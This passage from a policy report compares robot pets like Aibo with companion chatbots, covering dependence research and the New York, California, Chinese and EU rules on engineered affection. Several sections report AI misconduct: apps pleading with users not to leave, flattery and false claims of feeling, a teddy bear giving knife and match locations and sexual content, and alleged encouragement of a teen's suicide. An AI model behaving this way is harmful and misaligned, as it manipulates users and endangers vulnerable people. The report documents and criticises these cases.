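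A body also has drawbacks for a company that wants people to use its product constantly. People can't easily take an Aibo to work. De Freitas cites interviews with 14 Replika users, some of whom kept the app open during the working day or talked to it before bed.

### Thousands of owners and millions of users

Sony sold about 150,000 of the early Aibos over seven years. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in 2025, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues. If one in a hundred of them came to serious harm, a rate chosen only for illustration, that would be 200,000 people, more than the number of early Aibos sold. A risk that would affect few robot owners could therefore be a public health problem among chatbot users.

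People seek company from general assistants as well as companion apps. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed their British participants before the trial, 33% said they had turned to AI for company, a chat or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. Most used general assistants such as ChatGPT. In an American survey of 1,060 teenagers that De Freitas cites, 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one every day.

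The users also differ. Someone who spends $2,000 on a robot dog has usually thought about it first, and few 14-year-olds can afford one. Anyone with a phone can start talking to a chatbot when they are most upset, even at three in the morning.

### Do chatbot users become dependent?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the best-known trial, in which a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. At the end, they compared the groups on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

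In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported small differences between the groups, with the voice versions looking slightly better than text. In the revised version, they found no significant effects of the assigned voice or topic. But in every group, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot.

The trial can't show that heavy use makes people lonely, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The null result for the expressive voice is more informative, since the researchers did control the voice. It counts against the idea that a more emotional chatbot quickly makes ordinary users dependent. However, participants used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, most had never used a companion chatbot, and the trial had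 no group without a chatbot.

Kirk's trial gives more cause for concern. By the end, 23% of participants across the warm and cold versions liked the AI less but were sadder to part from it, a pattern the researchers see as an early signal of dependency. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. For a warm version combined with personal conversations, it was one more in every 11.

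Being sad to say goodbye is well short of dependence as defined here. The trial didn't require people to show that they couldn't stop or that their daily life had suffered. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access. It does seem clear that they gained little. Four weeks with a warm AI had no detectable effect on mood disorders, loneliness or general wellbeing, and people who discussed personal matters had very slightly worse emotional health at the end than people who discussed policy.

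#### What happens when people stop?

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and tested the effect of two weeks without AI. People who stopped using AI became less lonely and spent more time with others. Because the researchers randomly assigned people to stop, this is much stronger evidence than the link between heavy use and loneliness in the MIT trial.

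But the study provides little evidence about emotional bonds, because most participants used AI for practical purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Someone who stops asking ChatGPT for recipes may call a friend instead. If so, making chatbots less affectionate would not lead people to contact their friends more, because affection was not what kept them from doing so.

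The experiment probably also missed the people who would interest a regulator most, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who couldn't bear two weeks without their companion would presumably have said no.

Studies of people who do use AI for company have weaker designs. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with AI predicts lower wellbeing, through less contact with people. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes research that combined interviews with an analysis of social media posts. Users valued the emotional support and the chance to rehearse difficult conversations, but some signs of distress in their posts increased after they began using companions. Neither result rules out that people turned to AI because their lives were already getting worse.

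Attachment and dependence also seem to be linked to different outcomes. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human connections. Among the users, though, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. The survey covered only one point in time, so it can't show what caused these differences. It is still a good reason not to assume that everyone who enjoys a chatbot's company is harmed by it.

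The evidence of dependence is stronger for chatbots than for robot dogs, but researchers have also looked much harder for it in chatbot users. No study has paid 625 Aibo owners to go without their robots for two weeks.

### Toys and robot pets that talk

Some products now combine a body with a language model. Loona, a small wheeled robot pet from KEYi, can hold conversations using OpenAI's technology, and toy companies sell teddy bears that do the same. Moxie was an early example, and its shutdown showed that a child's companion can stop working when its servers close.

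The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested several AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. The worst was Kumma, a FoloToy teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o. It told testers where to find knives and matches, and in longer conversations it discussed sexual practices in detail. FoloToy stopped selling the bear after the report but later brought it back. Some of the toys tested also acted dismayed when told that the user had to leave.

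These tests show that companies sold toys with inadequate safeguards. They give little indication of how often a child would run into the same problem, because the testers were adults who set out to find the toys' limits. The tests also didn't examine whether children become attached to the toys. But a toy that protests when a child wants to go to dinner is using the farewell tactics of companion apps on someone who may not yet be sure what is pretend.

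Several risks probably add up in such a product:

- **Persuasion.** A chatbot can ask for things in words, and people are more likely to go along with a strange request from a machine in the room. A robot dog that could ask for a more expensive subscription might do better than either an app or a silent Aibo.
- **Lasting interest.** Students soon got bored with the desktop robot Eilik because it was predictable. A language model could keep such a robot interesting for much longer, which would be good for a lonely owner but would also remove one of the things that now stops most people from becoming too involved.
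- **Loss.** Either a broken body or a closed server can end the bond, and after a closure the silent body stays on the shelf as a reminder.
- **Privacy.** People tell chatbots personal things, and a robot adds cameras and microphones in the home.

Other risks may be smaller with a robot than with an app. A robot that costs hundreds of dollars will reach fewer people than a free app, and it can't follow its owner everywhere. A parent can also overhear a talking bear more easily than they can monitor a private chat on a phone. All of this is inferred from separate experiments, because nobody has yet compared the same character as a robot, as an app and as both over several months.

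### What Aibo can and cannot tell us about chatbots

Aibo shows that people can form a lasting bond with a machine that doesn't converse, so removing a chatbot's most affectionate phrases might not stop people from loving it. Aibo's owners bond with it even though they know it is a machine, so an on-screen notice saying "this is an AI" may also do little to weaken a bond with a chatbot. Hideko Mori's distress over her Aibo and the reaction to Replika's update show that a company can hurt people by withdrawing something they love, even if they never depended on it.

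We can't infer from Aibo how many chatbot users become attached, or how many of those come to harm. That Aibo owners have birthday parties and plenty of friends is no reason to reassure parents about a companion app, since those owners were adults who had bought a robot that couldn't flatter them or threaten suicide. Likewise, a clingy reply on PolyBuzz isn't evidence that a robot dog manipulates its owner, and the chatbot studies alone give a regulator little reason to worry about an early Aibo. The current Aibo is more like a chatbot because it has a cloud service.

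| | Robot dog | Companion chatbot | Evidence that the difference matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Gestures and sounds | Fluent conversation | Good for feelings and beliefs over four weeks |
| Care | Mostly the owner looks after the robot | Mostly comforts the user, but may ask for care | Weak; guilt didn't keep people talking |
| Control after sale | Little for early Aibos, more since 2018 | The maker can change it overnight | Good for short-term distress, poor for lasting harm |
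| Touch | Yes | No | Fair, but mostly from short, older experiments |
| Income | Purchase, plus a subscription since 2018 | Subscriptions, advertisements and extras | Good that some apps plead, weaker that profit is the reason |
| Number of people | About 150,000 early Aibos sold | Tens of millions of users | Clear for scale, unknown for the share harmed |

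## What do present laws restrict, and do they cover robot pets?

Most laws that limit emotional bonds with AI apply only to products that converse, such as companion chatbots and talking toys, so they don't cover a robot dog that only barks. The main exception is a European Union ban on exploiting vulnerable people, which can apply to products that don't converse, but only where significant harm is likely.

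Nearly all of these laws are recent, and several had not yet taken effect in early December 2026.

| Law | Whom it protects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | People who are vulnerable through age, disability or circumstances | In force since February 2025 |
| New York's 2025 AI companion law | Users of any age | In force since November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | All users, with extra rules for minors | In force since January 2026 |
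| China's measures on human-like interactive services | Users generally | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| California SB 1119 | Children | Signed 10 September 2026 |
| California SB 867 (toys) | Children under 16 | Signed 10 September 2026, ends 1 January 2031 |
| New York S9051B | People under 18 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| New York S9408A (toys) | Children of 12 and under | In force from 22 February 2027, for five years |

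### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York's S9051B is the most direct legal attack on engineered affection so far. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve features that a company may not offer to under-18s. Eight of them concern the relationship between the chatbot and the child:

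- suggesting that it is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character
- implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- giving "personal opinions" or making emotional appeals
- flattering the user
- bringing up the user's emotions unprompted
- using personal or health information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session
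- misleading minors about the fact that it is a machine and feels nothing
- simulating companionship in any other way that the state's attorney general bans by regulation

The other four cover encouraging suicide, self-harm or drug abuse, encouraging secrecy or isolation, putting engagement ahead of safety, and sexually explicit material.

Some of the clingy replies that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, such as "I exist solely for you", would plainly be emotional appeals under this law. The bill's sponsors had such behaviour in mind, as their memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). The experiment on these replies used only adults, so it can't show how strongly the replies would affect children.

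The law also affects adults, because a company may offer the twelve features only to someone whose age it has checked and who is not a known minor. A user's own word is enough only if the user claims to be under 18, so a 70-year-old who wants her chatbot to remember last week's conversation about her late husband must first prove that she is an adult.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

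### The toy ban is narrower than it sounds

Hochul signed S9408A, the ban on chatbot toys, on 24 November. Hughes (2026), in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, describes it as covering toys with artificial intelligence marketed to children of 12 and under. Hughes is correct about the age limit. The act, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026), uses a federal definition of a children's toy as a product that the manufacturer designs or intends for a child of 12 or younger to play with.

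But the ban doesn't cover every AI toy. It applies only when the toy contains an "AI companion", a term from the state's 2025 law. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a "sustained human or human-like relationship" by doing all of the following:

1. It remembers earlier interactions and the user's preferences, and uses them to personalise the interaction and keep the user engaged.
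2. It asks emotion-based questions that go beyond a direct response to what the user said.
3. It sustains an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The word "and" joins these conditions, so the ban covers only toys that meet all of them. A company could still sell a talking bear that keeps no memory of a conversation after the child switches it off, or one that never asks how the child is feeling. This limit is sensible if legislators mainly wanted to stop toys from forming bonds with children. But several of the worst results in tests of AI toys, such as telling a child where to find matches, had nothing to do with memory or affection, so a bear that falls outside the ban could produce them too.

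It is also unclear whom the state can punish. The prohibition covers anyone who makes or sells a chatbot toy, but the enforcement clause lets the attorney general act against an "operator", meaning whoever operates or provides the AI companion in the toy. A shop that stocks chatbot toys made by another company might argue that it is not an operator. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day for each violation.

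Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the ban, called it a temporary pause "so experts can study the impact on kids". In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), his office describes a task force of state agencies to conduct the study. The act provides for neither the task force nor the study. Unless someone else funds the research, legislators could know little more when the ban expires in 2032 than they do today.

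### California's companion chatbot laws

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires platforms to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot, and to repeat the message every three hours for minors, according to AP's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. Companies must also have a protocol to prevent content that encourages self-harm and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

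The reminders probably do little to weaken a bond, since Aibo's owners love it even though they know how it works. A reminder could still help a child who is unsure, or interrupt a very long session.

The state went further on 10 September 2026, when the governor approved SB 1119 (GovBuddy, *Senate Bill No. 1119*, 2026). LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that this law bars emotionally manipulative behaviour towards children and requires safety assessments, independent audits and better parental controls. Brinsa notes that it generally requires companies to take "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour. New York's law has no such allowance. It applies to a feature that produces a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction, so a single unintended sentence might be a violation.

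California's SB 867, signed the same day, bans toys containing a companion chatbot. CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) summarises the definition as covering AI chat systems that adapt their replies much as a person would and can sustain a relationship across conversations. That summary includes no requirement for unprompted questions about feelings, so California's ban probably covers some toys that New York's does not. California also sets a higher age limit, at under 16, according to the California State Senate's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*.

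### China and the European Union

China's measures took effect on 15 July 2026 and aim to reduce emotional dependence and excessive use. They cover adults as well as children, unlike the newest American laws. They apply to AI services that simulate human personality and conversation, a definition that fits companion apps but is a poor fit for robot dogs.

The Chinese rules concern what a service simulates, and Aibo simulates a puppy, so they seem not to cover it. A regulator who wanted to include Aibo could point out that it displays emotions from a list psychologists drew up for human faces, and that owners treat it as family. But how owners treat Aibo doesn't change what it simulates. The rules would more likely apply to a robot pet that chatted with its owner in the voice of a cheerful friend, whatever the shape of its body.

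Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system also distorts the person's behaviour, by design or in effect, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of an AI toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing on furniture.

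That provision can apply to a system that doesn't talk. If a robot seal cried more whenever its subscription was about to run out, and a woman with dementia kept paying with money she needed for food, that would come close to what the EU prohibits, provided the seal's software counted as AI. A seal that cries because nobody has stroked it for a while would not, since it is hard to see significant harm in stroking it more often.

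Loneliness alone may not qualify someone for the ban's protection. The Act's examples of a vulnerable social or economic situation are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority. It would be hard to include a healthy, comfortably-off widower who spends too much on a robot dog on those grounds, though he might qualify because of his age.

### Three products under the same laws

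Suppose a family owns a 2018 Aibo and a talking plush toy, and their sixteen-year-old uses a companion app on a phone. The plush toy, which is for their six-year-old, runs on a language model and remembers the child.

| | Aibo | Talking plush toy | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B | Almost certainly not covered | Covered | Covered |
| New York S9408A | Not covered | Covered if it meets all three conditions | Not covered, as it isn't a toy |
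| California SB 243 and SB 1119 | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| California SB 867 | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered, as it isn't a toy |
| China's measures | Probably not covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| EU ban | Only if it exploits a vulnerability and significant harm is likely | Same test | Same test |

#### The robot that only barks

S9051B applies to a "covered AI companion", meaning a generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". Aibo adapts, but it is unclear whether it has a natural language interface. It responds when its owner calls "come here", and the act allows an interface "via writing or sound" but doesn't define "natural language interface".

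A lawyer could therefore argue that half a conversation is enough. The argument would probably fail because of the word "generative", which in the act means producing synthetic content such as text, images or audio by imitating the data a model has learned from. Sony describes Aibo's software as mostly deciding what the robot should do next. A court might also consider that Aibo constantly behaves as if it were alive, so applying the act would require Sony to check owners' ages before allowing even simple behavior such as tail wagging.

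The law also covers anything that meets the 2025 definition, which requires neither generative AI nor a language interface. Aibo meets the first condition because Sony's servers store its memories. It may also simulate a human-like relationship, since the definition counts "companionship" as one. But it fails the other two conditions. Its whimper at the door may be an appeal for affection, but it isn't a question about the owner's feelings, and Aibo can't sustain a dialogue about personal matters because it answers with gestures such as tilting its head.

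Aibo falls outside these laws because it barks rather than converses. The toy ban would not apply even if Aibo could talk, because it is an expensive robot that Sony sells largely to adults, not a children's toy. But Sony could bring Aibo under the other restrictions with an update that let it converse. Those restrictions already reach Loona, a robot pet that can converse. If its maker wants Loona to seem alive to users in New York after 1 January, it will have to check their ages.

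#### The plush toy and the app

From 1 January 2027, S9051B will bar the plush toy from telling the six-year-old that it is happy to see her, because that suggests a character with human emotions. Shops can keep selling the toy until 22 February. After that, the toy ban applies if the toy also asks about her feelings unprompted and keeps up a conversation about her life. If the company removes those questions, it can keep selling the toy, subject to the rules on unsafe features.

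Neither act covers an ordinary stuffed rabbit that plays a recording of "I love you." That seems right, because a child soon learns that the rabbit plays the same recording for everybody.

The toy ban wouldn't apply to the sixteen-year-old, because he is too old and it doesn't cover phone apps, but he loses the most under S9051B. The app can still answer questions and respond when he says he is miserable. It can't call itself his girlfriend, tell him it missed him, or ask about the argument with his father that he described last Tuesday. California would let him keep more of this, as long as the company takes reasonable measures against manipulation. New York will allow all of it once he turns eighteen and proves his age.

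The robot dog, meanwhile, may greet both children at the door and whimper when they leave. Treating it differently makes some sense, because Aibo can't flatter the teenager's opinions or encourage him to keep secrets, and the evidence of dependence is stronger for chatbots. But the American laws don't require these risks to be assessed for each product, so a robot that doesn't talk but is designed to exploit a child's affection would fall outside them, just as a harmless one would.

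### Objections to New York's law

The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a 9 May memo from a New York employers' group, opposed an earlier version of S9051B. Some of its complaints no longer apply, because the final act does not include that version's ban on chatbots saying "I" or "me" or its provision letting injured people sue for punitive damages.

#### Too broad

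The council objected mainly that the bill's term "advanced chatbot" covered almost any generative AI tool that takes text or speech, including homework tutors, reading aids and coding assistants. Legislators changed the term to "covered AI companion" but kept essentially the same definition, so the objection still applies.

The final act exempts customer-service bots, tools that businesses use internally, and tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Unless a business uses it internally, an exempt tool must be unable to discuss anything outside its purpose. A chatbot that can only help with algebra might qualify, but the act does not exempt educational tools as such. In the Business Council's example, an AI tutor says "I think you did a great job on that answer", which might be a personal opinion, flattery, or both.

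Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, makes a similar point without opposing the law. She told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026, republished by ABC News).

The sponsors mostly answer that the harm can be serious. Assemblymember Alex Bores said lawmakers must act to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Senator Kristen Gonzalez told reporters that companies had "profited from rolling out chatbots to underage consumers".

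Raine's case is a good argument for covering general assistants, because ChatGPT was not sold as a companion and a law limited to companion apps could have missed it. Most of the British adults in Kirk's survey who turned to AI for company used general assistants. The case is a weaker argument for restricting praise, because the act bans encouraging suicide and secrecy in separate clauses. Those clauses would protect a boy in Raine's position even if the law still allowed the chatbot to praise his essays.

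#### Memory

Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar with peanuts in it. Under the twelve-hour rule, the chatbot may not be allowed to use the earlier conversation to warn her. The rule restricts using sensitive information about a minor's health, but a company could store that information for years without breaking this particular clause. Hochul described it differently at the signing, saying that chatbots would no longer be able to "keep" such information.

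There is reason to limit memory somewhat, because remembering is a large part of what makes a machine feel like a friend, and Sony relies on it for that purpose. A safety exception would have solved the peanut problem without changing the rest of the rule.

#### Age checks

The Business Council also argued that checking everyone's age requires collecting sensitive data about adults and contradicts the bill's definition of a protected minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. The final act kept both the age check and the definition. The age check matters more in practice, because a company that skips it can't safely offer the features to anybody.

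Until the attorney general's regulations are ready, the act requires companies to offer more than one method of checking age, including one that works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must then delete the data. These are decent privacy protections if companies follow them, but users can't easily tell whether their data was deleted.

#### Lost benefits

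Companies may decide it is simpler to block minors than to check every sentence their AI produces. The Business Council expects poorer students to suffer most, because they use AI in place of private tutors. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, has also warned about restrictions on homework help. Both groups represent businesses that would bear the cost, but the risk is plausible.

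*New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The act lets a chatbot respond to a teenager who brings up such feelings, but doesn't let it check on her the next day.

In Kirk's trial, a month with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on adults' wellbeing, which suggests that a colder chatbot would do most people no great harm. A teenager with nobody else to talk to may be an exception, but it is hard to say how much she would lose, because the trial studied only adults.

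The council's most reasonable request was that legislators see how New York's first companion law worked before adding another. That law had been in force for about six months when the memo appeared. But the case for going beyond notices doesn't depend on waiting, because people plainly bond with machines they know to be machines. This is a better argument for banning companions from guilt-tripping users than for banning them from remembering a peanut allergy a user mentioned yesterday.

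### Do any of these laws deal with withdrawal of support?

Almost none of these laws restrict how a company ends a service. Neither New York act requires a company to keep a service running, give notice before closing it, hand over a user's stored memories or release software that would let somebody else take over. SB 243 and the audits and assessments in SB 1119 concern how a chatbot behaves while it is running. The EU ban could apply to a company that tried to extract money from a vulnerable person by threatening them with the loss of a companion, but it doesn't oblige a company to stay in business. China may be a partial exception, since the 2025 draft of its measures required providers to notify users before taking features offline.

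These laws would not have helped Hideko Mori when her Aibo stopped moving, or the families whose Moxies lost their servers. Gounardes's office complains about toys that charge a subscription for an "always available" friend, a concern similar to the one about Sony's cloud plan. But the act that followed bans the toys and does not regulate subscriptions.

S9051B may even cause some teenagers to lose a chatbot's affection suddenly. If the company obeys the law, a sixteen-year-old who has spent a year with a chatbot boyfriend will find on 1 January that it no longer claims to love her and can't use anything personal she told it in December. Replika's users went through something similar in February 2023. The act has no transition period for existing users and doesn't require companies to warn them. The deadline falls about nine weeks after the signing, and companies could use some of that time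 to tell teenagers about the change.

The toy ban has less effect on children who already have a chatbot toy. It forbids companies from making, distributing or selling these toys, but not from running the servers for those already sold, so those toys can legally keep talking. Whether they do will depend on the company, which will no longer be able to sell them in New York or, if California's ban also applies, in California.

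## Which limits on engineered affection are justified?

A limit on engineered affection is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the comfort and fun it takes away. Limits that take away little therefore need less evidence to justify them. Nobody loses much if a chatbot stops pressuring users to stay, but a ban on tail-wagging would take away most of what Aibo's owners paid for.

The table applies this test to six kinds of limit. "Evidence" here means evidence that the harm happens, since hardly anyone has tested whether the limits would prevent it.

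| What the limit restricts | Harm it would prevent | Evidence | What people would lose | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelike looks and behaviour | Attachment, and any dependence that follows | Good for attachment, poor for dependence | Most of the pleasure | Neither |
| Claims to feel or to love | False beliefs, and a sense of duty to a machine | Fair for chatbots, weak for robot pets | Some warmth and fiction | Chatbots, and advertising for both |
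| Appeals that discourage leaving | Unwanted extra time with the product | Good for short delays, poor for lasting harm | Almost nothing | Chatbots and talking robots |
| Charging for continued access | Overpaying to keep a companion | Weak | Income that keeps servers running | Both, if they need a server |
| Supply to children or people with dementia | Confusion, distress and neglect | Mixed | Comfort for those who like the product | Both, with conditions |
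| Withdrawal of support | Sudden loss of a companion | Good for short-term distress, poor for lasting harm | Lower prices, perhaps some small makers | Both |

### The British principle against exploitation

In September 2010, two UK research councils brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences, who drafted five rules for robotics. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints them. The rules apply to the people who design, sell and use robots, because a robot can't be responsible for anything. Sony's engineers, by contrast, had written a law for the robot itself, requiring Aibo to love its owners.

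In its semi-legal wording, the fourth rule is that robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and that their machine nature should be transparent. In the version for the general public, nobody should use "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable users.

A company could argue that the semi-legal wording doesn't protect a typical Aibo owner, because she isn't deceived. The public wording could protect her even if she sees through the illusion, which makes it the better basis for a limit. But neither wording defines "vulnerable", and a healthy, prosperous woman of fifty may be easy to overcharge simply because she adores her robot.

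The drafters hoped that robot pets would comfort people who can't keep animals, but worried that once an owner was attached, a manufacturer might claim that the robot had needs and charge for meeting them. They proposed letting anyone "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, perhaps by scanning a bar code or looking the robot up in a register.

Boden and colleagues say this rule was the hardest to phrase, and Collins (2017), in *Vulnerable users*, questions whether it describes the nature of robots correctly. Most Aibo owners would learn little from a register. It would be more useful if it listed what the robot does when its subscription is about to run out.

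The principles aren't law, although a British standard on the ethical design of robots, BS 8611, incorporates them.

### Lifelike looks and behaviour

A limit on lifelike design would target attachment itself, which isn't a harm. Such a limit probably wouldn't work well either. People loved the 1999 Aibo despite its hard plastic body and mechanical walk, and owners invented much of its personality.

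Limiting a chatbot's warmth is more plausible, because users would lose less. In Kirk's four-week trial, people rated the warm versions about 7 points more likeable than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but no more helpful.

A limit on chatbots' warmth is hard to set. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so a rule that only toned down the warmest chatbots might leave their users more attached. A rule strict enough to avoid this would make every chatbot rather cold, even for people who enjoy a friendly one and come to no harm. It would also have to cover general assistants. The same researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on relationship-seeking behaviour, and the scores rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale.

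### Claims to feel or to love

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research on Replika users who felt obliged to attend to the chatbot's supposed feelings and needs, and sometimes put those needs before their own. The evidence comes from Reddit posts about mental health, so it can't show how common this is.

An AI companion's claims to be real can also hurt people who don't believe them. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of posts about Character.AI, describes a user whose chatbot kept claiming to be "real". The claims made the user wish it were real, and knowing it wasn't then became painful.

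Kirk's trial suggests that a month of conversations with a warm AI slightly increases belief in AI consciousness. The warm versions claimed to have feelings, but they also joked, confided in users and showed interest in them, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the effect came from those claims.

A total ban on these claims would rule out harmless fiction. An adult who writes a love story with a chatbot wants the character to say "I love you". A narrower rule would require a truthful answer to a sincere question. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes that an AI system should say what it is whenever a user directly asks. The same rule could cover questions about feelings, and the love story could continue afterwards. When software can't tell whether a question is sincere or a line of dialogue, an unwanted truthful answer does less damage than a false one.

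A robot dog makes no claims in words, so for robot pets the rule would apply to advertising.

### Do reminders help?

Most people already know that their companion isn't human, yet many proposals rely on telling them so repeatedly. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of the people who saw no label knew that they had talked to a chatbot. Nearly 30% of that group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

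Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested labels on 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the participant's side. Some saw no label. Others saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a statement that such agreement can harm relationships and wellbeing.

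The plain "not human" banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and feel slightly less inclined to use it again. But they remained just as convinced they were in the right, were no more willing to make amends, and felt just as understood and cared for.

This was a single short conversation about a quarrel, so it is only indirect evidence about attachment. Labels can sometimes work. *Toward Meaningful Transparency* found that telling people a chatbot was trying to persuade them about a policy made it less persuasive. But people may find it easier to discount an argument about policy than reassurance about their own behaviour, and affection is probably closer to reassurance.

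Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human might even do harm, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in an opinion paper summarised in the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They say people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, so a reminder could encourage the confiding that builds attachment. It could also make an isolated person feel more alone. Their most serious worry is that a reminder might lead someone to want to leave this world to join the chatbot in its own, a wish that a young person who died by suicide expressed in their last message.

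No trial has shown that reminders cause such harm, and one message can't show what a reminder would have done. But the evidence that reminders weaken a bond is also poor. It makes sense to tell people once, clearly, at the start, and again when they ask. A six-year-old with a talking bear may need to be told more often, preferably by a parent. There is little reason to interrupt an adult's conversation about a bereavement every few hours with a reminder of something they already know.

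### Appeals that discourage leaving

The case for stopping a chatbot from pleading with users when they say goodbye is much stronger. In De Freitas's experiment, such replies kept people talking, but not because they were enjoying themselves. The wellbeing app Flourish doesn't use them.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which gives design guidance for teenagers' chatbots, recommends that a companion show no jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves. It still allows a stable personality with some emotional nuance. This approach is a sensible default for adults too. An adult who wants to write scenes with a jealous lover could turn it off, as long as a clear request to end the session still ended it.

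A robot dog's whimper is a milder case, because the owner has usually left before it starts and a real dog would whimper too. A robot that whimpered whenever somebody reached for its off switch would be more like the chatbots, and the same rule should apply to it.

### Charging people to keep a companion

Makers have power over an owner who loves one particular robot, but there is little evidence so far that they have used it. Price controls would be premature and could backfire by making it harder to pay for the robots' servers.

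Smaller protections would cost honest companies very little. A companion shouldn't ask for money or act distressed because a payment is due, the abuse Boden and colleagues had in mind. Companies should give owners plenty of notice before raising prices. If an owner stops paying for a while, perhaps because she has lost her job, the company should keep the companion's memories for a stated period.

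### Children and people with dementia

Small children may not know that a robot pet's affection is pretend, and people with dementia may be unable to find out. That justifies more caution, but not a ban on every robot pet. A care home can take the robot away from a resident who dislikes it, and should keep track of staff hours, because residents who are content with a robot still need nursing care.

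Talking toys need stricter rules because they can plead, flatter and encourage secrets. Yang and colleagues, who studied the shutdown of the children's robot Moxie, also want companies to explain before the sale that a child may become deeply attached, which they compare to the side-effect warnings on medicines. Such a warning could help parents, although there are no figures yet on how often children are badly affected.

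Their proposal for a parents' dashboard is less attractive. It would show how often a child uses the robot, analyse the child's language for signs of attachment and flag possible dependence. A parent can often see without a dashboard that a child is spending every afternoon with a robot. Analysing the child's speech for phrases such as "I love you" would give the company another intimate record of the child and might alarm parents about ordinary affection.

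### When the maker stops

#### Duties after Moxie

Yang and colleagues divide responsibility for a child's loss among five groups:

- The company should manage its money soundly and plan for closure.
- Developers should build a robot that can outlast the company.
- Marketers shouldn't promise a friend who will always be there.
- Parents should set limits on use and help the child cope with a loss.
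- Government should oversee the industry and perhaps guarantee some continuity.

The list is useful, but its duties aren't equally important. A parent can explain why Moxie has stopped talking but can't make it talk again. Only the company can build an offline mode before it sells the robot, so the company should bear most of the responsibility.

Yang and colleagues also go further than their evidence when they write that their finding "mandates" offline functions. Their survey shows what some of the public would accept, but it can't show that children cope better with a simpler robot than with none.

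Their best proposal would require a company to show, before the product goes on sale, that it has insurance, money in escrow (held by a third party) or a written plan for closing down. This answers the objection that a bankrupt company can't pay for servers, because the money would already be set aside. The requirement would raise prices and might keep some small companies out of the market, but that seems justified for a robot sold to children as a friend.

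#### Designing the end of a chatbot

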